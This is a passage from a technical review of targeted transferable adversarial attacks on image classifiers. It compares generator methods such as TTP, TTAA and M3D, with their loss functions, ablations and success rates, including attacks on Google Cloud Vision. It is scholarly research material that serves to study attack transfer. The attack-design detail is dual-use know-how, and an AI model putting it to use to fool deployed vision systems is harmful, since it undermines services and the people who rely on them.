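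The near-zero cosine between the models' gradients is a weak explanation on its own for why targeted attacks transfer poorly, because untargeted attacks transferred well between the same models. It is also hard to interpret. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a value that looks like zero can still be well above chance, and even a slight alignment can add up over hundreds of small steps. The mismatch between the models' target regions seems more important than the angle between their gradients. All of this evidence comes from attacks on individual images, and Liu and colleagues tested no generators.

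### Features that two models share

Boundaries come from the features that a network has learned, so differences between boundaries may go back to differences between features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

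$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It could be a faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of fire trucks, but that a change of a few brightness levels can add or remove. Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using such features, because they improve its accuracy.

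To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, every class had a fixed wrong class, so that all dogs, for instance, might be labelled "frog". A new classifier trained on this set could have learned to label anything that looks like a dog "frog". On ordinary test images, it chose the fixed wrong class only 16.2% of the time and the correct class 43.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned the correct classes from the perturbations, which therefore contained real information about their target classes.

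To link this to transfer, they trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with ResNet-50, and measured how often adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary models with each architecture. The examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the perturbations. Targeted attacks gave the same result. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and some other property of the architectures could explain both measurements.

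This explains why attacks transfer better than it explains why they fail. By extension, an attack should fail when it relies on features that the victim has not learned, or on quirks of the surrogate that are not features of the data. There is some evidence that perturbations of the second kind also exist. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran deliberately constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and that classifiers could not learn the correct classes from them.

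Robust and non-robust features may be less distinct than their definitions imply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two are entangled, so a perturbation can look meaningless and still be related to features that people recognise. The paper uses this finding to make targeted examples that transfer well.

Ilyas and colleagues used no generators either, but two observations about generators fit their account. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP with "snowmobile" as the target class against two networks from the same family and looked at its output before clipping. Against DenseNet-121, the output showed mostly the blades of snowmobiles, and against DenseNet-169, it showed patterns like the pine trees in the background. The pine trees are a real pattern in the data, since people do photograph snowmobiles in front of them. A generator can still overfit to its surrogate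 by learning such a pattern, because a victim model that has learned less about the background would respond less to it.

The other observation concerns batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. Gu and colleagues describe experiments in which it made networks depend more on non-robust features, and in which attacks transferred better from surrogates without it. Naseer and colleagues found that TTP transferred better to victims with batch normalisation than to those without it. Both results make sense if much of the attack's effect comes from non-robust features, although batch normalisation also changes networks in other ways.

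### Sharp minima

An attack may also stop at a sharp minimum, where the surrogate's loss is very low at the altered image but rises steeply around it. A slightly different model would have its minimum in a slightly different place, so the same image would have a high loss on that model. A small shift matters less if the loss is low over a wide area. Qin and colleagues attribute poor transfer to sharp minima.

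Their remedy, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), looks for an image whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} \ell\big(f_s(x'+n),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate and $t$ is the target class. At each step, the attack first takes eight small steps to search for the added noise $n$ that maximizes the loss. It then changes $x'$ to lower the loss with that noise added. The best version starts searching for $n$ only after 100 of the 400 steps, but it still needs about seven times as many gradient computations as an ordinary attack.

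RAP improves targeted attacks. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it raised the success rate of a plain iterative attack from 4.5% to 14.3%, and of an attack with momentum from 6.3% to 29.6%. A stronger attack, which also resizes and shifts the image, improved from 74.9% to 88.5%.

It is less certain that flatness is the reason. Qin and colleagues checked that RAP finds flatter regions by moving the finished images in a random direction and plotting the surrogate's loss, but only for untargeted attacks. The argument is also based on a slight change in the surrogate's weights, but a victim with another architecture has a different set of weights. And flatness seems to account for only part of the gap. Random resizing and padding took the plain attack from 4.5% to 62.6% without searching for flat regions, although it may lead to flatter regions as a side effect.

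The evidence is missing for generators. Qin and colleagues compared their success rates with those of TTP but did not measure how flat the loss is around a generator's output. There is some reason to expect it to be flatter than around an iterative attack's output. An iterative attack can tune each image until it sits exactly at a minimum of the loss, even a narrow one. A generator uses the same weights for every image, so its perturbations are always slightly off, and near a narrow minimum such small errors would greatly increase the training loss. This would fit GAP's large lead over MIM, but it is only a guess.

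### The class impression in the weights

Naseer and colleagues also give an explanation specific to generators. They say that GAP and CDA learn the surrogate's "class impression" of the target, and that this impression does not fully represent the real images of the class.

The term "class impression" comes from *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), a paper on making universal perturbations without training photographs. To obtain a class impression, the attacker starts from an image of random noise and changes it step by step until the classifier assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. The resulting image shows what raises that class's score and is derived entirely from the classifier's weights. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that different starting noise gives different impressions. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* then trains a generator on these impressions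 instead of photographs.

A class impression is probably incomplete, since the weights only have to separate fire trucks from other classes. A generator that learns from the target score relies on the same weights. However, the 2018 paper is weak support for the claim. It used class impressions in the hope that they could stand in for real data, and it concerns perturbations that fool a classifier on any image, not transfer to a chosen class. Naseer and colleagues did not measure how complete an impression is, or whether more complete impressions transfer better. The results for the perturbation without the photograph come closest to such a test. They confirm that a pattern can produce a high target score on one surrogate and have little effect on other models. But they come from TTP, which was trained on real images of the target class, so access to real images did not prevent the problem.

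### How much the class-boundary signal explains

The claim is that a class-boundary signal, a loss computed only from the surrogate's score for the target label, causes the overfitting. For generators, the most direct evidence is an experiment in which Naseer and colleagues added the parts of TTP one at a time. They trained against ResNet-50 and attacked a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, which made it hard to attack. With only the new loss, which compares the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images and for real images of the target class, the transfer rate was more than twice that of GAP or CDA. They also trained a generator on the features of a network trained without class labels, and it too beat GAP and CDA, so a targeted attack evidently does not need a class boundary.

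A result from Zhao and colleagues suggests the opposite. As a baseline for M3D, they trained a generator against one fixed ResNet-50. M3D's attack loss is cross-entropy on the target label, so this baseline learned from a class-boundary signal, without target-class images as a guide. The table compares its rates with those published for GAP and TTP, in per cent.

| Victim | GAP | Zhao and colleagues, one fixed surrogate | TTP |
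|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 78.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 13.0 | 24.2 | 30.2 |

The baseline beats GAP by 10 to 17 points on every victim and comes within about 2 points of TTP on three of the four ordinary ones, so the class-boundary signal alone cannot explain GAP's low figures. The baseline smooths and clips the generator's output, where the original GAP scales it, and uses a different learning rate from the one Naseer and colleagues report. Any of these differences could matter, and none gives the generator more information about the target class. TTP has a clearer lead on VGG-19 and the stylised model, so its loss may help most when the victim is very different from the surrogate.

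Results from iterative attacks support the same conclusion. Random resizing raised the plain attack's success rate from 4.5% to 62.6%, even though the loss was still the surrogate's logit for the target class. Resizing made it harder for the attack to use patterns that work only at one exact size and position, and many of the surrogate's quirks are probably patterns of this kind.

The class-boundary signal is better described as permitting overfitting than as forcing it. Many perturbations produce the same scores on the surrogate, and which one training produces depends on factors such as smoothing, resizing and the choice of surrogate. Saturation of the cross-entropy loss may also contribute to overfitting.

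### Whether generators depend less on class boundaries

Two publications from 2023 seem to contradict each other on how much generators depend on class boundaries. In their survey, Gu and colleagues list weaker dependence on these boundaries as an advantage of generators, which they attribute to generators' ability to model latent distributions (the range of internal features that a set of images produces). Feng and colleagues write that most generators still rely too much on the target label and the classification boundary of the white-box model.

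The survey describes what a generator can do. The network itself isn't tied to a class score, and TTP, the survey's example, uses a different signal. Feng and colleagues describe how researchers had trained most generators. Their examples include AdvGAN and CDA, which take their targeted signal from the surrogate's output for the target label, as an ordinary iterative attack does. A generator depends on the class score only if its training loss uses that score, so the same network can be trained either way.

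The two also compare generators with different baselines. GAP transfers far better than MIM although both learn from the target label, so in 2021 it was reasonable to say that generators overfit less than iterative attacks. GAP's drop from 98% to 6% shows that they could still overfit a great deal. A generator trained with a better signal still depends on its surrogate. TTP compares perturbed images with real ones only through the surrogate's outputs, and with VGG-19 as the surrogate, its success falls from 98.5% on that model to 27.2% on ResNet-152.

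## Training on images of the target class

TTP trains the generator using real images of the target class. To target "fire truck", Naseer and colleagues run photographs of fire trucks and the perturbed images through the surrogate, and train the generator until the surrogate's outputs for the two groups agree. The target label no longer appears in the loss.

Training uses 1,300 photographs of each target class, all from the ImageNet training set. These photographs need class labels, but the 50,000 source images do not. A full training run uses each target photograph about 770 times.

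### The two-way KL loss

At each step, the attacker draws a batch of source images and a batch of target photographs and compares them in pairs. Let $p$ be the surrogate's softmax output for a perturbed image and $q$ its output for the target photograph in the same pair. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two lists of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

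It is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so the loss adds both directions and averages over the $N$ pairs in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(i)}\|\,q^{(i)}\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^{(i)}\|\,p^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a surrogate has three classes, and the generator has already raised the fire-truck probability of a dog photograph to 0.90, the same probability the surrogate gives a photograph of a real fire truck. The last two rows of the table show the derivative of each loss with respect to the perturbed image's logits.

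| | Fire truck | Garbage truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for the real fire truck | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Probabilities for the perturbed dog | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Derivative of cross-entropy | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Derivative of the two-way KL | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.15 |

Cross-entropy on the label "fire truck" is $-\ln 0.90 = 0.105$ for both images, so it does not distinguish the perturbed dog from a perfect match. The KL divergences in the two directions, 0.079 and 0.103, add up to a loss of about 0.18, whereas a perfect match would have a loss of zero.

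A gradient descent step on either loss raises the fire-truck logit and lowers the dog logit. Cross-entropy also lowers the garbage-truck logit slightly, whereas the two-way KL raises it, because the surrogate assigns a small garbage-truck probability to real fire trucks. Other classifiers have probably learned the same resemblance between the two classes, since it comes from the photographs, so a perturbation that reproduces it is more likely to transfer.

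Cross-entropy keeps pushing the target probability towards 1, however weakly, but the KL gradient is zero once the surrogate's prediction for the perturbed image matches its prediction for the real one, even if the target probability is only 0.90. TTP still transfers better than GAP, whose loss includes a logarithm that keeps the gradient strong. This is some evidence that fading gradients were not the main problem for generators.

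### Augmented copies

TTP applies the same loss to altered copies of the source images. Each copy gets a random rotation, crop, horizontal flip, colour change or conversion to greyscale. The generator perturbs the copy within the usual budget, and the surrogate's output $\tilde{p}$ for the result goes into a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{aug}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{p}^{(i)}\|\,q^{(i)}\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^{(i)}\|\,\tilde{p}^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

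Training does not augment the target photographs, and the attacker uses no augmentation at test time. The released training script, *train.py*, makes two copies of each source image, one of them rotated, so the generator runs three times for each original.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the copies raised the average targeted transfer rate from 63.5% to 78.8% on VGG-16, and from 17.8% to 30.3% on a VGG-16 trained on stylised images. The benefit varied greatly by target. On the ordinary VGG-16, "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while "grey owl" stayed at about 57%.

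Naseer and colleagues attribute the gain to the generator learning target features that survive transformations, since an unknown model may transform them differently from layer to layer. The order of operations doesn't quite support this, because the random rotation or crop comes before the generator and is never applied to the finished perturbation. In iterative attacks with random resizing, by contrast, the transformation is applied to the perturbed image and so tests whether the pattern survives. A simpler explanation for TTP's gain is that the copies give the generator more varied training images, which makes it harder to rely on a pattern that works only on upright, normally coloured photographs.

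### Neighbourhood similarity

The third loss compares images within a batch. For the perturbed images, Naseer and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the surrogate's output $a_i$ for image $i$ and its output $\tilde{a}_j$ for the augmented copy of image $j$. For the target photographs, they compare the outputs $b_i$ and $b_j$ directly:

$$S^s_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot \tilde{a}_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|\tilde{a}_j\|}, \qquad S^t_{ij} = \frac{b_i \cdot b_j}{\|b_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

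A softmax over each row turns the similarities into probabilities, $\bar{S}^s$ and $\bar{S}^t$, and the loss is again a two-way KL:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{sim}} = \sum_{i,j}\bar{S}^t_{ij}\ln\frac{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}{\bar{S}^s_{ij}} + \sum_{i,j}\bar{S}^s_{ij}\ln\frac{\bar{S}^s_{ij}}{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}$$

In a batch of three, the first fire truck image might have similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to itself and the two others, which become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 after the softmax. The first perturbed image might have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, because the surrogate's outputs for the other two still resemble those for a beach and a face. These become 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. The loss for this row is about 0.05, and the generator can reduce it by making the surrogate's outputs for the three perturbed images more alike. The total loss is the unweighted sum $\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{aug}} + \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{sim}}$.

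In the released code, the third term, the neighbourhood loss, has almost no effect. The formula divides each pair's dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, but *train.py* divides every dot product in the batch by the sum of those products. If all 20 vectors in a batch are equally long, each similarity is a twentieth of the cosine. The differences between the rows shrink by the same factor, and since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of these differences, the loss is about 400 times too small. The paper nevertheless reports a further gain from this loss. Either the experiments used different code or something else caused the gain, so little of TTP's performance should be attributed to the neighbourhood loss.

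### How far the loss avoids class boundaries

Naseer and colleagues say that TTP matches the perturbed images to the target distribution in the surrogate's feature space without needing information about class boundaries. However, when the surrogate is trained on ImageNet labels, the "features" are its 1,000 class scores. Class boundaries are where two of these scores are equal, so a loss calculated from the scores depends on the boundaries.

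TTP does use more of the surrogate's knowledge than a label does. If $w_i$ is the list of last-layer weights for class $i$, as in the earlier formula for cross-entropy, then the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ with respect to the features $\phi$ in the layer before is

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,w_i$$

Cross-entropy can only move the features towards $w_t$, the weights of the target class. The loss used here also moves them towards the weights of any class that scores higher on real fire trucks than on the perturbed image, which in the example is the garbage truck class.

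The advantage shrinks if the surrogate assigns nearly all its probability to the target class on the target photographs. As $q$ approaches 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ approaches $-\ln p_t$, the ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001)$ and the same perturbed dog, the divergence is 0.096, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.105. Such predictions are likely in practice, because the ImageNet surrogates were trained on these photographs.

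The other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, retains some information even then, because it contains the logarithm of $q$, and the logarithms of tiny probabilities can differ a lot. If the surrogate gives a real fire truck a probability of 0.0019 for "garbage truck" and 0.0001 for "dog", leftover probability on "dog" raises the generator's loss more than the same amount on "garbage truck". Naseer and colleagues don't report how confident their surrogates were, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

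TTP's loss compares each perturbed image with one randomly paired photograph. The generator does not receive the photograph as input, so the loss is lowest when its output is close on average to all the photographs. It is therefore also misleading to say that TTP matches a distribution.

Suppose the surrogate outputs (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for half of the fire-truck photographs and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) for the other half. The output with the lowest average loss is about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04), which matches neither kind. To match the full distribution, the generator would have to produce both kinds equally often, which this loss discourages. The generator therefore learns a summary of how the surrogate scores the class, which has more detail than a label but leaves out the variety of the photographs.

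### TTP's results

The table compares TTP with CDA, the stronger of the two earlier generators in most of these tests. It gives the percentage of images that each victim model assigned to the target class, averaged over ten targets at a perturbation budget of 16. Rows marked "paintings" show results for generators trained with paintings as source images.

| Surrogate | Generator | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
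|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CDA | – | 16.26 | 16.22 | 5.73 | 8.35 |
| VGG-19 | TTP | – | 45.77 | 45.87 | 27.18 | 32.63 |
| VGG-19 | TTP, paintings | – | 45.53 | 42.90 | 26.72 | 31.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | CDA | 42.77 | – | 54.28 | 44.11 | 46.01 |
| DenseNet-121 | TTP | 58.90 | – | 68.72 | 57.11 | 56.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | TTP, paintings | 57.91 | – | 71.35 | 55.57 | 53.45 |
| ResNet-50 | CDA | 64.58 | 73.57 | – | 70.30 | 69.27 |
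| ResNet-50 | TTP | 78.15 | 81.64 | – | 80.56 | 78.25 |
| ResNet-50 | TTP, paintings | 73.09 | 84.76 | – | 76.27 | 75.92 |

TTP's lead over CDA is largest with the worst surrogate, VGG-19, at 21 to 30 percentage points. When generators trained against VGG-19 attack Wide ResNet-50-2, TTP succeeds almost four times as often as CDA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the lead is 8 to 14 points. The two generators are within 1 point of each other on the surrogates themselves, so TTP's advantage on other models does not come from a stronger attack on the surrogate. Training against several related networks at once raises TTP's success rates further.

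The choice of ten targets does not seem to have favoured TTP. In a test with 100 target classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, both generators did worse, but TTP's lead on the four ordinary victims grew to between 16 and 23 points. Some classes remained much harder to target than others. DenseNet-121 assigned the target class to 95% of images when the target was "lipstick", and to 50% when it was "rapeseed".

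Paintings work almost as well as photographs for the source images, and sometimes better, so the attacker does not need photographs resembling those the victim will receive. The target photographs still came from ImageNet, however, so these results do not show how TTP would perform with fire-truck pictures from elsewhere, or with 50 of them instead of 1,300.

Images of the target class do not guarantee good transfer. FDA, an earlier iterative attack, also used them, to train small classifiers that recognise the target class from a surrogate's inner features. Naseer and colleagues compared the methods on a smaller set of 450 source images per target. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the best version of FDA reached the target on 48.3% of images, CDA on 75.7% and TTP on 84.4%. CDA had only the target label and still beat FDA, so in this comparison training a generator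 mattered more than having the images.

Naseer and colleagues also tested the other parts of TTP in their ablation on the stylised VGG-16. Adding smoothing to the two-way KL helped, and adding the augmented copies brought the next large improvement. The full method did better after one epoch than GAP and CDA did after 20. One epoch is only 2,500 updates, so TTP's lead does not depend on long training.

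### A surrogate trained without labels

In one experiment, TTP learned from a surrogate trained without labels and still beat GAP and CDA, which used a surrogate trained with them. This is the strongest evidence that a targeted attack can work without class boundaries. Naseer and colleagues used MoCo (Momentum Contrast), which trains a network to recognise when two altered views come from the same photograph. Like ChexNet, such a network has no score for "fire truck", but TTP only needs outputs to compare.

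In this experiment, the generator could learn the target only from the 1,300 photographs. The softmax no longer gives class probabilities, since it runs over features that don't correspond to classes. The loss still works because two images have the same softmax output only if their features differ only by a constant added to all of them.

The experiment also fits the idea that different networks learn some of the same features from the data. Although the victim models were trained with labels and MoCo without them, a pattern that resembled fire trucks to MoCo often resembled them to the victim models too.

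The MoCo result is weaker evidence that class boundaries cause overfitting. GAP and CDA lacked the augmented copies, which on their own added 15 points on VGG-16 in the other experiment. MoCo's training also rewards features that stay stable under crops and colour changes, and such features might transfer better for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare two surrogates with the same architecture, one trained with labels and one without. It would also train a generator that learns only from the target label with the same augmentations.

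### The same generator with only a label

Zhao and colleagues came close to running the missing half of that test with the baseline that they trained against one fixed ResNet-50. They do not write out its loss, but it follows from their formulas. The full M3D generator minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(D_1(x'),t\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(D_2(x'),t\big) + \big\|D_1(x') - D_2(x')\big\|_1$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two surrogates. With only one surrogate, the second term disappears, and so does the third, since there is no other model to disagree with. What remains is cross-entropy on the target label.

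The rest of M3D's training seems close to TTP's. *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2023) reports that M3D uses the same generator network and the same kinds of augmentation as TTP, but does not say whether the augmentations were on in the ablation. Zhao and colleagues adapted their code from TTP's but trained their released generators for ten epochs, half as many as TTP. Their learning rate of 0.0002 is twice the one in the TTP paper but matches the default in *train.py*, so the two methods may have used the same rate.

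In the earlier table, this label-only generator roughly matches TTP on three of the four ordinary victims. TTP is clearly ahead only on VGG-19 and on the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the target photographs contribute. On VGG-19, TTP beats GAP by about 20 points, and the label-only generator beats it by 13. If the augmentations were on and nothing else important differed, the photographs and the KL loss together account for the other 7 or so points, about a third of the gain. Under the same assumptions, they account for about a third of the gain on the stylised ResNet-50, a seventh on ResNet-152, and none on the other two victim models.

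This seems to contradict TTP's ablation, in which the KL loss alone more than doubled the transfer rates of GAP and CDA. Without augmentations, the KL loss steers the generator away from many patterns that only the surrogate responds to. Augmentations may rule out many of the same patterns, which would leave the loss less to fix and make the two results compatible. The victims also differ, since TTP's ablation used the stylised VGG-16, and the label-only generator still falls short on hard victims of this kind.

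Zhao and colleagues ran their ablation only with ResNet-50, although TTP's largest gains came with VGG-19 as the surrogate. They also copied TTP's figures from the original paper instead of training both generators under the same conditions. Replacing the KL loss with cross-entropy in TTP's script, and changing nothing else, would isolate the effect of the loss for any surrogate.

### Feature and label discriminators

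TTP takes its signal from the surrogate's output. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues added a second signal from an inner layer. They argue that class scores alone preserve too much of the original class, and that inner features transfer better because the middle layers of different networks respond in similar ways. Their method, the Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack (TTAA), uses two networks that they call discriminators.

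The label discriminator is the frozen surrogate, and its loss is the same two-way KL as in TTP. The feature discriminator is a small network with four convolutional layers, which trains alongside the generator. It receives a feature map from one inner layer of the surrogate and estimates the probability $D(r)$ that the map came from a real image of the target class. If $r'$ is the feature map of a perturbed image and $r_t$ that of a target photograph, the losses for the generator and the feature discriminator are

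$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{label}} - \ln D(r'), \qquad \mathcal{L}_D = -\ln\big(1 - D(r')\big) - \ln D(r_t)$$

The paper swaps the two terms when it expands the second loss, but its algorithm has them right. If the discriminator gives a perturbed dog a probability of 0.2, the generator's feature loss is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.5 lowers it to 0.69. Training also updates the discriminator so that it can again tell the perturbed images from real fire trucks. TTAA's discriminator is trained to detect whether the features look like the target class. AdvGAN also trained a discriminator against its generator, but to detect whether the image looked unaltered.

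In principle, using a discriminator comes closer to matching a distribution. If the generator averages several kinds of fire truck, it produces features that no real fire truck has, and the discriminator can learn to reject them. But the generator could also fool the discriminator by imitating one common kind of fire truck every time. Both networks get information about the images only through the surrogate, so the discriminator can't identify which features other models share.

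TTAA's third component, random perturbation dropping, removes several random squares from the perturbation during training. The generator has to spread the target pattern across the image because any one region may be missing. Unlike TTP's augmentations, this tests the finished perturbation with parts missing.

Wang and colleagues tested TTAA on three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTAA made DenseNet-121 predict the target class on 95.1% of images, compared with 41.2% for TTP. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its lead was smaller, for instance 90.5% against 78.6% on DenseNet-121 and 80.5% against 78.4% on ResNet-152. An iterative attack that adapts its surrogate to the data distribution did better than TTAA on some victim models.

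TTAA's advantage over TTP depended heavily on the source images. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested on paintings, TTAA's success rate from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 dropped to 39.1%, slightly below TTP's 42.5%. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it dropped only to 81.0% and stayed ahead of TTP. They do not explain the sharp drop with VGG-19, which cannot be a simple failure to generalise from paintings to photographs because the test images were also paintings.

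In their ablation on three pairs of models, the label loss alone had the lowest transfer rate for every pair. Adding the feature loss raised the rate considerably, and adding random dropping raised it again. The chart's axis ends at 80%, below the headline result for one of the pairs, so the chart probably shows the experiments on paintings. Wang and colleagues did not test the feature loss without the label loss. They say that inner features alone fail to trigger the target class, but the MoCo result gives some reason to doubt this, since those targeted attacks were made from features without class scores.

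The figures are also somewhat optimistic because of how the inner layer was chosen. Wang and colleagues trained generators on many layers, measured how well each transferred to the victim models, and used those results to pick a layer for each surrogate. An attacker with no access to the victims would have to choose a layer by testing on other models, and the best layer for those might not be the best for the victims.

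## Building target-class patterns into the generator

TTP uses photographs of the target class only in the loss, so its generator never receives them as input. Two later methods feed target-class photographs into the generator, where they change how it processes each image.

### Content and style

Feng and colleagues begin with a causal graph in which every photograph has two causes. Content is the object that a person would name, and style covers the textures and colours that tend to come with it. People judge the class by content alone, but a network also learns which styles go with which labels. Its prediction is then a sum over styles $s$:

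$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,s)$$

Suppose there are only two styles, glossy red and everything else, and a network gives a photograph of a dog a 0.05 probability of being glossy red. If the probability of "fire truck" is 0.6 given glossy red and 0.01 otherwise, its overall probability is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04. A perturbation that raises the probability of glossy red to 0.9 raises the probability of "fire truck" to about 0.54, even though the photograph still shows a dog. Feng and colleagues conclude that a targeted attack should inject the style of the target class.

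The graph treats content and style as independent, which does not fit the rest of the argument. If glossy red were equally common in photographs of dogs and fire trucks, a network could learn nothing about the label from it. None of the experiments test the graph, so it serves better as motivation for the method than as evidence.

### The pattern prototype

Inside the generator, an image becomes a stack of feature maps, or channels. Feng and colleagues describe the style of the target class by two numbers per channel, a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$, which they call the pattern prototype. At each training step, the method

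1. passes a batch of target photographs through the generator and derives $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ from their features;
2. normalises each channel $X$ of the source image by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$;
3. multiplies the result by $\gamma_t$ and adds $\beta_t$;
4. updates a running average of the prototype.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\mathrm{AdaCN}(X) = \gamma_t\,\frac{X-\mu(X)}{\sigma(X)} + \beta_t$$

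For example, in a channel with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 7 becomes 2 after normalisation. Multiplying by a scale of 0.5 and adding a shift of 4 then gives 5. The technique comes from artistic style transfer, where the scale and shift come from a painting.

After training, the attacker uses the running average and no longer needs target photographs, so the finished generator applies the same scales and shifts to every image. A normalisation layer with ordinary learned constants could do this too, so the prototype gives the finished network no new ability. If the prototype helps, it must be because training with it produces better weights.

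### Kernels that adapt to the image

The second change concerns the convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that a layer slides across its input. Earlier generators use the same kernels for every image, which Feng and colleagues believe limits their success. They add a kernel $\Delta W$ that depends on the image to the fixed kernel $W$:

$$\Delta W = \alpha_1 W_1 + \alpha_2 W_2 + \dots + \alpha_N W_N$$

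Training sets the kernels $W_1$ to $W_N$ and a query for each kernel. A query is a list of numbers that the layer compares with the image's features. For each query, the layer averages the features across the image, giving more weight to positions that match the query better, and reduces the average to a single number, $\alpha_i$. If an image gives $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.2$, the layer's output is the output of the fixed kernel, plus half the output of $W_1$, minus a fifth of the output of $W_2$.

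An ordinary generator can already adapt its perturbation, since the image is its input. The extra kernels only make larger adjustments easier.

### Results of the combined method

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images with eight target classes and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the average percentage targeted transfer rate over six victim models.

| Surrogate | TTP | Feng and colleagues |
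|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| VGG-16 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 31.1 | 52.8 |

The method keeps all three of TTP's losses, so the gain of 5.3 points with ResNet-152 should come from the architecture. The method also blurs just the perturbation, which is all its generator outputs, whereas TTP blurs a complete image.

The method's lead over TTP is smaller in other tests. In the supplement, Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-152 on 49,950 validation images and ten target classes, and the lead averaged only 2 points across three victim models. JPEG compression also removes most of the lead in the one case with exact figures, where VGG-16 is the victim. The method reached the target on 69.6% of uncompressed images, against 62.8% for TTP, but at a JPEG quality of 70 the rates were 54.8% and 54.1%. Much of what the new architecture adds may therefore be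 fine detail that compression destroys.

The large gain with Inception-v3 is due more to TTP's weak result than to an advantage of target photographs. Yang and colleagues trained a generator against Inception-v3 using only target labels, and it averaged 54.6% on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The method of Feng and colleagues averaged 54.7% on the same four models. The comparison on the other two victim models is unreliable because the figures Feng and colleagues list for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 are identical to those Yang and colleagues published for DenseNet-201 and a later version of ResNet-152.

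Feng and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, their method succeeded in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 8% to 10% for four iterative methods. The criterion was generous, since the target only had to be among the top ten labels, and "bird" or "beak" counted as a success for "grey owl". They did not test TTP on the service.

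It is unclear whether the prototype, the adaptive kernels, or both help, because neither the paper nor the supplement reports results for either module alone. Feng and colleagues tested two to eight kernels, but not zero, and found little improvement beyond four.

They also found that transfer rose steadily as the number of target photographs went from 50 to 1,000. All the plotted rates are between 55% and 70%, so even 50 photographs were enough for a fairly strong attack, whereas TTP's published results all rely on 1,300. The photographs are used in both the prototype and the loss, so the improvement could come from either.

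### The Gaussian proof

Feng and colleagues say that a proof about a simplified classifier guarantees the effectiveness of their method. In the proof, source and target images follow normal distributions with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$. Each pixel varies independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ in the two classes. They multiply the source images by $A$, a diagonal matrix with the ratios $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, which gives both classes the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They then shift both classes so that their means are $-\mu$ and $\mu$, where

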